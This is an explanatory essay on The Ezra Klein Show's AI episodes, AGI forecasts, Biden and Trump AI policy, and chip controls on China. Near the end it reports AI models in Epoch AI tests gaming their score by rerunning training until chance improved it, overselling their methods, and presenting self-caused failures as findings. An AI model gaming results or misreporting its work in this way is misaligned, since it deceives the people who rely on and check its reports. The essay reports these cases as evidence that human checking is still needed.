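# The Ezra Klein Show on AI and the Liberal Debate over Preparing for AGI

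## What is The Ezra Klein Show, and what has it said about AI since 2021?

*The Ezra Klein Show* is an interview podcast from New York Times Opinion, with new episodes usually on Tuesdays and Fridays. Its host, Ezra Klein, a liberal columnist at the newspaper, talks with a guest for about an hour, often longer. The show's Apple Podcasts page lists climate policy, the future of the Republican Party, psychedelics and science fiction among its subjects. The show has discussed artificial intelligence (AI) repeatedly since June 2021, including in at least six episodes in 2026.

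Klein came to AI from domestic policy. He started as a blogger, ran a policy blog at the Washington Post, and in 2014 co-founded Vox, a website that explains the news, where he began the podcast. He left for the Times in November 2020. The New Yorker's *Ezra Klein's Big-Tent Vision of the Democratic Party* (2025) introduces him as co-author of the best-selling *Abundance*. The book, written with the journalist Derek Thompson, argues that liberals should make it easier to build and invent what people need.

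Reliable figures for the show's audience are hard to find, but it had 13,576 ratings on Apple Podcasts in early 2026. *Time*, *Vulture*, *Esquire* and *The Atlantic* named it one of the best podcasts of 2021, according to the blurb The New York Times supplies to the audio service TuneIn.

Much of the show's AI coverage is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Ben Buchanan, the top AI adviser in the Biden White House, defined it in his episode as "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quoted that definition in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* (March 2025) and thought it reasonable. The definition excludes narrow systems such as AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that only predicts the shapes of proteins. It doesn't require physical work, and the word "almost" leaves room for argument about whether a given system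 qualifies. The episode description for The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* sets a higher bar, requiring the system to beat humans at these tasks.

An AGI timeline is a forecast of when AGI will arrive. Governments care about the date because hiring experts, writing rules and setting up agencies all take years.

### The main AI episodes

- June 2021: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, argued that AI would create enough wealth for everyone if society managed it responsibly, the theme of The New York Times' *Sam Altman on the A.I. Revolution*.
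- 2023: Gary Marcus questioned whether ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, was as intelligent as it seemed, in an episode that the summary service getAbstract lists as "A Skeptical Take on the AI Revolution".
- Spring 2024: Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explained why he expected rapid progress to continue, in The New York Times' *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*
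- 4 March 2025: Ben Buchanan discussed what the Biden administration had done about AI and what he thought its successor should do.
- Later in 2025: Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety research, made his case that companies should never build superintelligent systems.
- 24 February 2026: Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, talked about AI agents, which carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions, and about jobs, in an episode that appears in Ezra's Bookshelf as *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (2026).
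- 6 March 2026: Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the Trump White House's AI action plan, criticised the administration's treatment of Anthropic in The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic*.
- 21 April 2026: Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running for Congress on AI regulation, came on *The Ezra Klein Show* while a political fund backed by AI company founders was spending millions against him.
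- 29 September 2026: Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, called industry self-regulation "insane" in The New York Times' *Bill Gates's Blunt Warning on A.I.* (2026)
- October 2026: David Robinson, who had led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation, explained his resignation in an interview that Josh Marshall reviewed in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*.
- 9 October 2026: Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, argued that AI resembles earlier revolutionary technologies, in The New York Times' *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026).

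### Klein's view in 2021 and 2023

At first Klein was more interested in the politics of AI than in when it would arrive. In the same month as the Altman interview, he spoke with Brian Christian, whose book *The Alignment Problem* he called the best he had read on AI's main technical and moral questions. CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), a notice from a research centre with which Christian is affiliated, lists government use of algorithms and social inequality among the topics. Altman's essay interested Klein for a similar reason. *The A.I. Revolution, Trillionaires and the Future of Political Power* (Bownds, 2021), a blog post, quotes Klein praising the essay's attempt to imagine what "true artificial intelligence" would do to politics.

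After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, Klein called the output of such systems "surprisingly hollow" on his show. He compared it to bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. Klein had asked a chatbot for a college application essay about a childhood car accident. It produced an excellent essay, with martial arts and hospital volunteering, but none of it had happened. He worried less about deliberate lies than about a flood of plausible rubbish that would make useful information harder to find.

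Klein nonetheless thought Washington should act. In mid-2023 he told Rob Wiblin how it should do so. Wiblin was from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many in the movement feared that AI could wipe out humanity. Klein was friendly to them but often found them exasperating.

Klein thought "we need to pause because you might kill everybody" was a losing political argument for slowing AI down. He preferred to make companies meet a standard before releasing a product and let that cause the delay. His example was interpretability, the ability to explain how a model arrives at its output. No company could do this well in 2023, so a strict legal requirement would have made the major systems unlawful until somebody worked out how. Klein admitted that explaining models this way might be impossible.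 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had heard the same warning but kept explainability in his plans for AI legislation.

Liability could slow companies too. US law largely protects social media firms from responsibility for what their users post, and Klein did not want that protection extended to AI companies. He compared a model to a microwave oven. The manufacturer is not liable if somebody uses the oven as a club, but it is liable if the oven explodes when a four-year-old presses all the buttons. An AI company would likewise be liable for harms that it could reasonably have predicted or tested for, and courts would argue over what "reasonably" meant. Companies already knew that users could "jailbreak" their models, or get around the safety restrictions, so Klein thought it would be plainly negligent to release a model that could give real help with a bioweapon. He did not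 believe models could do that in 2023.

He was less enthusiastic about several other proposals. He liked independent audits in principle, but he had talked to auditors and doubted that anyone understood the models well enough, so a pass might give false comfort. Licences for training the largest models made sense to people who saw AI as a weapon, but looked like a government-protected monopoly for Google, Meta and Microsoft to people who saw it as consumer software. Klein also questioned how an international inspectorate modelled on the one for nuclear energy would be enforced, asking whether anyone would bomb Brazil for building its own model.

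Klein had the fewest reservations about public funding. Wiblin asked about a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", in which governments would spend billions on research into keeping AI under control. Klein supported the spending but disliked the name, because he did not think the public saw the need for anything on that scale. He also wanted well-paid experts inside government, perhaps 300 in one place, who could advise, regulate, audit and possibly build models for public purposes. If Wiblin feared that companies would use safety money to make AI more powerful, Klein argued, Congress could write the purpose into the appropriation, as it does for energy and medical research. He thought an agency with a slightly wrong mission was still worth having, since Congress could redirect it later.

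This programme depended on AI improving at a moderate pace, which Klein then thought more likely than a sudden leap. If AI did leap suddenly, he thought government could do almost nothing but hope. He told Wiblin that "policy does not stay ahead of exponential progress curves."

Klein also thought that people worried about AI risk gave too little attention to how companies would make money. Investors put large sums into chatbots because they had an obvious route to profit, while nobody to his knowledge had paid DeepMind for solving protein folding with AlphaFold. He suggested government prizes, such as a billion dollars for an AI that solved a named scientific problem. He also favored barring companies from profiting by using AI to manipulate consumers, for instance through companion chatbots that get to know their users over years. Competition between companies, and between the United States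 and China, made all of this harder, because people tended to find the warning that a rival would get ahead more persuasive than any other argument. He conceded that he had no finished policy for changing these incentives.

Klein's most practical advice in the interview was about timing. He expected Congress to legislate only after something had gone wrong, probably something banal such as a death, a power failure or a huge online scam. Political scientists call this pattern of long stillness and sudden change punctuated equilibrium. Legislators in a crisis turn to whatever proposals are available, so the proposals must already exist in detail and come from people they know and trust. A think-tank report with seven readers can matter a great deal if five of them are congressional staff. Yet Klein's friends in AI safety, though terrified, often did not know which members of Congress were working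 on the subject. Many had taken jobs at the companies building the systems they feared, and few had moved to Washington.

He named CSET, a Georgetown research centre, as an exception and said that Schumer had chosen to launch his AI framework there. 80,000 Hours corrected him in a note within the episode, saying that Schumer had spoken at CSIS, a different think tank with a similar name. The correction removes his best example of the strategy working, though the strategy does not depend on it.

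### How his view moved

In the same interview Klein said he had "a fair amount of scepticism" that AGI would come soon, and that he was waiting to see whether the next generation of models brought a big jump. In the spring of 2024 he introduced Amodei by observing that people who build AI tend to place science-fiction scenarios about two years away. Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* was mentioned again in that episode.

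By March 2025 Klein had come to think that AGI was probably close. He opened his introduction to the Buchanan episode by saying that it would arrive "in just a couple of years", a forecast he attributed to people at AI companies, researchers who follow their work and former White House officials. Many of them had been calling him to say that the country was not ready. Marcus, who missed the "old Ezra", complained that Klein gave hardly any reasons beyond this testimony and a good experience with Deep Research, a tool that writes research reports. Marcus added that the companies need people to believe AGI is imminent to justify their valuations, and that they may have persuaded officials who lack technical training.

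Marcus had a point about the testimony. Those groups talk to one another, so their agreement counts for less than if each had reached its view separately. But Klein had said in 2023 what would change his mind, and changing it after two more years of new models was not in itself credulous. He and Marcus disagreed about whether the jump had come. The shorter timeline did make Klein's own programme harder to carry out, since two or three years is very little time to build the public institutions he had recommended.

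The 2026 episodes present mixed views of AI. According to the description of the Clark interview, "it isn't clear yet" whether agents make their users much more productive, but there are few signs that progress is close to levelling off. In September Klein was struck by how frightened Gates seemed. Robinson and Narayanan appeared within days of each other in October. By Marshall's account, Robinson joined OpenAI in 2023 sceptical of both AI boosters and prophets of doom, and left unable to rule out catastrophe. Narayanan rejects the picture of AI as an "alien mind" for which history offers no guide. Klein called the choice between that picture and a more ordinary one a "simple but hard question". Although he interviewed a sceptic, nothing in these descriptions shows him retreating from the view he held in March 2025.

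### How far the episodes travelled

Several episodes ran more than once. The Times journalist Kara Swisher ran the Altman interview on her podcast while she was on holiday, and Klein's show repeated it in December 2022 as *Who Wins — and Who Loses — in the A.I. Revolution?* (2022). *Hard Fork*, the Times's technology podcast, reran the Clark interview on 27 March 2026 during a week off, under the title *How Fast Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (The New York Times, 2026). All of these reruns stayed within one company, and two of them filled a holiday gap, so they are weak evidence of outside demand.

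The published replies are better evidence. Marcus answered the Buchanan episode at length within days, and Klein emailed him to dispute one point. Marcus had praised Buchanan for urging humility about AGI; Klein thought Buchanan had meant uncertainty about what to do, not about when AGI would come. Marcus added the correction and allowed that Klein might be right. Marshall, who edits a liberal news site, recommended the Robinson interview to his readers while suspecting that both men had absorbed some of the industry's assumptions about "intelligence" and "rogue behavior". Other podcasters also wanted Klein as a guest on the subject, as in The Last Invention's *Ezra Klein on the Uncertain Politics of A.I.* (2025)

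None of this shows that an episode changed a law or an official's mind. The people who replied were mostly writing about AI already. Influence may also have gone the other way, since Buchanan was one of those who contacted Klein, and his episode may have carried a view from Washington to the public. A large audience would not prove influence either, if Klein was right about the report with seven readers. Rob Blackie, a British digital strategist, found that Klein was among the political writers Biden administration staff most commonly followed on Twitter. This hints that he reached people like those seven, although following a columnist on Twitter does not mean listening to his podcast.

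## How soon did the show say AGI would come, and how has that held up?

In March 2025 Klein told listeners that AGI was two to three years away. His range ends in March 2028, so it is too early to say whether he was right. AI has since improved faster than most forecasters expected, especially in mathematics. But in autumn 2026 the best models still failed ordinary research and office tasks, and AI had not had a large effect on national output or employment.

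### Amodei's exponential curve

In April 2024, Amodei gave the show's fullest argument for expecting very powerful AI soon. He based it on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. AI companies planned to keep buying more of both, so he expected the improvement to continue. The New York Times introduced him as someone who thought AI progress was already on the steep part of its curve.

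Amodei saw no single point at which improving models would become AGI. New Savanna's *Dario Amodei on "AGI" and the exponential curve* (2024), a blog post with long extracts from the interview, quotes his comparison with a trip to Chicago. From far away a traveller talks about "Chicago", but on arrival the useful questions are about neighbourhoods and streets. Models were already general in 2024, better than people at some things and hopeless at others. Amodei did expect moments when society would notice the progress, as when chatbots suddenly caught the public's attention although the models behind them had improved smoothly. Biologists might find that their field was moving three times as fast as before, and later ten times.

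Amodei admitted that he had little evidence for this. Forecasts from the curve had come true for a few years, and he expected them to keep coming true "by induction". That is a reasonable way to predict the next year, but not to predict when a trend will end. The New Savanna blogger thought scaling would stop producing gains within a decade or two, which would still leave Amodei right about the 2020s.

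Cost was one possible limit. Klein pointed out that if the cost of a model kept rising tenfold, it would soon reach $100 billion and shut out all but the largest companies. Amodei basically agreed, though he expected an active market in small models and in products that use the big ones.

He also gave dates. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* reports several, including dates for two levels of the four-level scale Anthropic uses to assess danger. At level 3, AI could greatly help with biological weapons or state disinformation, and at level 4 it could replicate and evolve by itself.

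| Amodei's forecast, April 2024 | Source | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models costing about $1 billion by early 2025, then $5–10 billion in 2025 and 2026 | New Savanna | Hard to grade, because companies rarely publish the cost of one model |
| Level 3 as early as 2024 or 2025 | The Decoder | Early dates have passed; Anthropic does the assessing |
| Systems like those in science fiction in two to five years | The Decoder | Open until spring 2029 |
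| Level 4 between 2025 and 2028 | The Decoder | Open until the end of 2028 |

Some coverage left out the date ranges. This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able…*, which relayed a Futurism story about AI that could copy itself, gave only the earliest date in its headline. A reader who remembers only that headline would think Amodei's forecast has already failed.

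Klein was more sceptical about what the companies would do if the forecasts came true. Amodei said he was uncomfortable with so much power being in private hands and that it should not stay there in the long run. Klein compared this to the prayer for chastity, "but not yet". Amazon had just put $2.75 billion into Anthropic, and Klein doubted investors would let a government take over once even more money was at stake. He also complained that the companies were trying to build a superintelligence when researchers could perhaps see a way to understand a model only as complex as an inchworm. Amodei thought interpretability research was further along than that, but he shared the worry that models were improving faster than anyone's understanding of them.

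Two years later, Amodei still expected "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, as he said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). A commentary, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, notes that Anthropic was investing more cautiously than such a forecast would suggest. It had a practical reason, since a firm growing tenfold a year can ruin itself by buying too much capacity slightly too early. Still, its spending allowed for the possibility that these systems would arrive later than he forecast.

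### Klein's claim in March 2025

Klein's own claim was easier to check. He said during the Buchanan interview that perhaps the most transformative technology in human history was "landing in a two- to three-year time frame". According to the New York Times description, insiders also told him that AGI would come during President Trump's term, a looser deadline because the term runs until January 2029. The description also uses the phrase "something like AGI", so people could argue over whether a near miss counts.

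Klein relied mostly on what insiders had told him. He chose Buchanan as a guest partly because Buchanan had no connection to an AI company. Buchanan therefore didn't have an AI company's financial motive, but that doesn't show that a White House adviser could judge the technology independently of the people building it.

Klein's other reason was his good experience with OpenAI's Deep Research. He has spent his career reading and commissioning research, so he could tell whether a report was useful to him. But one good tool is little evidence of when AGI will arrive. Klein needed a trend to support a date. Amodei had offered one the year before, but by Marcus's account, Klein did not set it out in the Buchanan episode.

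### Marcus's reply

Marcus saw "almost zero chance" of AGI within two to three years. He agreed that AGI would matter enormously when it came. His case was that AI still lacked four abilities:

- Generalising to new cases, however little they resemble the training data. OpenAI's o1-mini could not reliably multiply very long numbers, which any good calculator can do.
- Reasoning reliably over abstractions. He took the unpredictable errors of large language models as evidence that they could not.
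- Keeping track of individuals and their properties without inventing things. Chatbots still made up facts, and objects in videos from OpenAI's Sora sometimes broke the rules of physical existence.
- Understanding complex structure in language, in both grammar and meaning. Here he cited new experiments by Elliot Murphy and colleagues, of whom he was one.

Marcus had drawn up the same list for a book published in 2001. He reasoned that problems still unsolved after a quarter of a century of work, and recently half a trillion dollars of spending, would not all be solved by 2028, though some might be. He thought AGI was possible in principle but expected slow, difficult progress.

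The age of the list is limited evidence because most of the money came recently, and the slow early decades are a poor guide to what it could achieve. Marcus also wanted a "principled solution" to each problem, whereas Buchanan's definition depends only on what a system can do. A model could become reliable enough to meet that definition without anyone finding a principled solution.

Marcus's complaint about the episode itself was stronger. Besides warning that insiders had an interest in the claim, he listed evidence that Klein and Buchanan had left out. OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 to mixed reviews after more than two years of expensive work, and Marcus believed the company had originally meant it to be GPT-5. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, had also disappointed, despite being 15 times the size of its predecessor. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had suggested that simply making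 models bigger was bringing smaller returns, and acknowledged that AI had so far done little for GDP. Some reviewers of Deep Research, the tool that had impressed Klein, found that it made up a lot, and even its admirers saw no originality in it.

Marcus thought listeners needed to hear this because costly policies, such as chip export controls and building energy-hungry infrastructure, depended on the forecast. If language models were the wrong route to AGI, the country would be spending heavily on the wrong technology, so he wanted public research into alternatives as a hedge. He was also annoyed by the suggestion that believers in imminent AGI were outsiders whom nobody in power took seriously. Musk, Altman, Amodei and Biden's former adviser all believed AGI was coming soon.

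Klein's emailed correction, about what Buchanan had meant by humility, left their disagreement about the date where it was.

### Narayanan's different objection

Narayanan's argument allows for AI to keep improving. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who warmed to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. They don't use "normal" to mean mundane or predictable. Electricity was normal in their sense, and it transformed society.

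The essay "AI as Normal Technology" separates progress in AI methods from the building of useful products, and both from adoption. A laboratory can make a breakthrough in a week, but hospitals, courts and schools take much longer to change their procedures, train staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. It therefore predicts that the largest effects will take decades.

This is the background to the title of Narayanan's episode, "Intelligence Isn't Power". Intelligence helps solve problems, while power is the ability to change the world, which depends on money, equipment, legal authority and other people's cooperation. Amodei hoped AI would speed up biology, for example, and a model might design a promising drug overnight, but somebody still has to make it, recruit patients and wait to see whether they get better.

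There are two good replies to Narayanan's argument. First, AI research needs no patients and few permits, so a company could use its models to build better ones without waiting for the rest of society. Second, people can quickly give a system power if they think it will be profitable. A firm that lets an AI agent control its accounts and computers has removed several of the barriers he describes, and its competitors may feel they have to do the same.

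Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt there is much middle ground between their position and AI 2027, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and reaches superintelligence, all within 2027.

### What had happened by December 2026

Progress has come closer to that scenario than most people expected. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that AI was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75% in July. Both helped write AI 2027 and were grading their own work, but they did report that progress was slower than in the scenario.

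In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared predictions from a wider group of forecasters with 18 months of results. He too had a stake, because he had argued in the month of the Buchanan episode that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Experts did better but still predicted slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much. What they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

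This counts against Marcus's advice to discount what the industry says, or at least against discounting it heavily, but it doesn't prove Klein's sources right. If "a couple of years" from March 2025 stretched in the same proportion, AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2031, and most of that range falls after Klein's deadline.

The biggest errors were in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a great open problem, such as one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven $1 million prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though Todd noted the next month that formal validation could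 take several years. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who had foreseen such progress, and Marcus had dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved an even more famous result, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, as Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day and found every step valid.

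How Alpöge and Claude divided the work matters for the argument about AGI. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial late suggestion. The first version ran to 17 million lines of code. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), an attempt to turn it into ordinary prose passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*, 2026).

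AI did much worse at inventing a new way to train AI. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked for a training method better than a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its own method ran, and seems to have done so by copying earlier work. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still fell short. The test covered one task and used one comparison paper, and Epoch AI plans to repeat it with others.

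These results count against Marcus more on some of his four abilities than on others. The Riemann proof most weakens his claim about abstraction, because it is a very long piece of abstract reasoning in which every step is correct. He could reply that he had asked for reliability, and that a model that makes many mistakes can still finish with a perfect proof because Lean rejects bad steps. That is fair, but people also use calculators and colleagues to catch their errors, and Buchanan's definition does not exclude tools.

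The evidence on whether AI can generalise to new cases is mixed. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude had no finished proof to copy. Earlier in 2026, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, had played down AI's successes in mathematics, arguing that some of the problems were obscure rather than deep and that models mostly recombined known techniques. The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous problem in mathematics, so the objection about obscurity doesn't apply to it. The paper's claim that models rely on people to frame the task and correct their course holds up better, because Alpöge took part in the search. The failure in Epoch AI's test also supports this claim, because the model had to find the idea, try it out and judge the results alone.

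The proof is weak evidence on whether models still make things up, because Lean would have caught any invented steps. Epoch AI's test is more worrying. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and wrote in their working notes that this would inflate the result. They then oversold their methods in their reports. This looks more like misconduct than the confusion about facts that Marcus described, but either way a person has to check the work. None of these tests dealt directly with grammar and meaning, the last item on his list.

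In November, the AI Futures Project nevertheless moved its forecast dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. That standard is higher than Buchanan's, so an AI that met it before 2028 would fulfil Klein's prediction months before its deadline.

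Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR thought anything from 1.3 to three times was plausible, and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up. The forecasters' own model had given such an acceleration less than a 4% chance only three months earlier, and they could not say with confidence why it had failed. A surprise that large is a good reason to change a forecast, but also to treat the new one as tentative, particularly when it depends so much on one company. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

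On this record, Marcus's "almost zero chance" was far too confident, even though AGI may well miss Klein's deadline. Klein was also too certain for the evidence he offered in March 2025, but his forecast looks more plausible now than it did then. The trend Amodei described has held, and the dates for his most dramatic predictions have not yet arrived.

Narayanan's view is harder to judge because nearly everyone agrees with him about the economy so far. Todd reports that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Businesses are buying AI. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning at a rate of $100 billion a year, which superforecasters had not expected even by December. But at the end of 2025, workers were using AI for only 5.7% of their tasks.

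Epoch AI's explanation for the gap is that the models' work saves some time, but an employer can't yet hand over the job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the best models some of the group's everyday work and graded it as they would an employee's. The top models met 65% of the requirements on average, and a person still had to fix the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

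If this explanation is right, the economic effects could come quickly when models meet the standard for many tasks at once. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and the group has already automated part of that work. Narayanan would expect most institutions to move much more slowly than a small research group that studies AI. The two accounts will lead to different predictions when models can do whole jobs in hospitals, banks and government offices, and those employers have to decide whether to let them.

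## Was the US government ready, and what did the race with China have to do with it?

The US government was not ready for AGI when Klein interviewed Buchanan in March 2025. It had a small institute for testing AI models and strict limits on selling chips to China, but no law let it stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Competition with China was one reason, because President Trump argued that slowing American companies would help their Chinese rivals.

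### What the Biden administration did

Buchanan was a scholar of cyber conflict before he joined the White House. The New York Times describes him as having been "at the nerve center of policymaking on A.I. for years", so he could tell listeners what officials knew and what they had tried. His independence from the AI companies made his claims about the technology more believable, but he was less believable on the government's readiness because he was partly judging his own work.

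The administration began by asking AI companies for voluntary commitments that nobody could enforce. In May 2023 the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI came to the White House, and in July seven companies agreed to test their models before release and protect them from theft. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

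Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of this compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets a president demand information from industry. A company had to tell the Commerce Department if it was training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had then passed. It also had to explain how it protected the model from theft and hand over the results of its safety tests, but it could release the model regardless of those results.

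The Commerce Department then set up the AI Safety Institute, whose staff could test models themselves. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* mentions two advantages of government testers, their access to classified intelligence and their expertise in nuclear, biological and chemical defence. A company would struggle to check whether its model gives away weapons secrets that its own staff are not allowed to know. But the institute's access to models depended on the companies' consent.

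In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum directing the institute to seek early tests of at least two new models and the intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spies. A framework published with it banned some uses of AI, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The memorandum also pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. Klein seems to have thought they were too slow, since he called it "slightly damning" that Biden's staff had not used Claude to write confidential memos. Marcus thought this remark was the low point of the episode, because putting secrets into a language model is presumably a security risk.

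On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the 2023 order, ending its reporting requirement, but left the memorandum in place. His administration kept the testing institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, dropping the word "safety".

### Buchanan's case for rules, and the missing plan

Buchanan argued that safety regulation had been good for the early railroad industry, and the history supports him. In 1893 Congress required trains to have air brakes and automatic couplers. The couplers meant workers no longer had to stand between moving cars, and the brakes let railroads run longer and faster trains. But both inventions already existed and worked, so Congress only had to make the railroads install them. Nobody has yet invented a device that reliably keeps an AI agent within its instructions, so a law can't require companies to install one,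 though it can require them to test models and report accidents.

He also thought security around AI was too loose, and gave San Francisco house parties as an example. This matters for competition with China because a foreign government that steals a finished model does not need to train its own.

Buchanan told Klein that even harsh governments used to be unable to watch everybody in a large country, and that AI could remove that limit. Belshaw's *Heaven is high, and the emperor is far away* quotes his answer at length. He was uneasy about the United States as well as China, because societies sometimes revise their laws after people break them, and perfect enforcement would leave no room for that. The administration had asked the Justice Department for principles on AI in criminal justice. Machines might treat similar cases alike, but they might also discriminate, and Buchanan saw "a risk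 of a fundamental encroachment on rights" if police used them widely and without checks. These dangers don't depend on AGI, so they deserve attention whoever is right about the timeline.

Klein was less satisfied with what Buchanan proposed to do about AGI itself. He asked why people who expected the technology in two or three years had so few plans for it. Buchanan thought it was consistent to expect AGI soon, based on the trend, without having "the 14-point plan" for 2027 or 2028. He appealed to humility and did not claim to know in advance the right answers to the decisions the next administration would face.

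That is a fair answer to questions such as how to tax an economy in which AI does much of the work, because the right policy depends on facts nobody has yet. It is a weaker answer on testing, security and hiring experts, which would help under almost any forecast. Klein had argued in 2023 that legislators in a crisis use whatever proposals are ready. On that view, uncertainty is a reason to draft several plans, even if some may never be needed.

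Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist who once worked for Klein, wrote about this gap ten days after the episode. In *Nobody knows what to do about AGI*, Lee (2025) observed that many people want policymakers to take AGI seriously, and asked what that would mean in practice. His title was a little too sweeping, because by then officials knew how to set up a testing institute and require safety reports, and had done both. But they had not agreed on how to respond if a test went badly.

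### The argument for racing China

The Biden administration did have a definite policy on China. The reasoning behind it runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI will bring great economic, military and intelligence advantages.
2. The United States therefore has to stay ahead of China in AI.
3. Building and running these systems takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so the United States should keep those chips out of China.

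Buchanan told Klein that "profound economic, military and intelligence capabilities" would follow from AGI. This is most plausible for hacking, because an attacker can use a software weakness the same day a model finds it. Other advantages would take longer, because Narayanan's point about slow institutions applies to armies too.

Marcus asked whether a six-month lead would become permanent because of some weapon that nobody could copy or defeat, or would only raise GDP a little. He thought rivals would copy almost anything useful that language models could do. He also feared that the government was undermining the American lead by cutting research institutions, while a Chinese group was doing promising work on a different approach to AI.

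DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just given him a good example. In January 2025 it released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for R1's underlying model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research and the purchase of chips. It also let anyone download R1, so the rest of the world no longer trailed the US in this kind of model either.

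A lead might last longer once AI does much of the AI research, because the company in front could keep pulling further ahead. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is an early sign that this could happen. But a company keeps such a lead only if nobody steals the model, so the security problem Buchanan complains about matters as much to the race as export controls do.

Even a valuable lead doesn't rule out regulation, because a country that is a year ahead can spend a month on safety tests and still be ahead. Anyone who uses China as an argument against a rule should say how large the lead is and how much the rule would shorten it. Trump has opposed slowing down in more general terms, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). By October 2026, some AI company leaders disagreed with him. Amodei had called for the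 industry to slow down, and Altman had backed the idea.

AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, which cites the Buchanan episode, goes further by calling the US government the "chief enabler" of the AGI race under both Biden and Trump. It argues that belief in the race gives governments an excuse to ignore the harm AI already does. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Biden, whose order also dealt with discrimination and privacy. Still, his strictest rules applied to foreign buyers of chips, while American developers had to file reports.

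### Do the chip controls work?

Chips are an attractive target for export controls because very few companies can make the best ones. Freethink's *Governing AGI* dates the main controls to October 2022, when the Biden administration banned the sale to China of high-performance AI chips and some of the tools for making them. In January 2023, Washington persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling chip-making equipment to China. In December 2024, it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls. This memory feeds data to an AI chip quickly enough to keep it from sitting idle.

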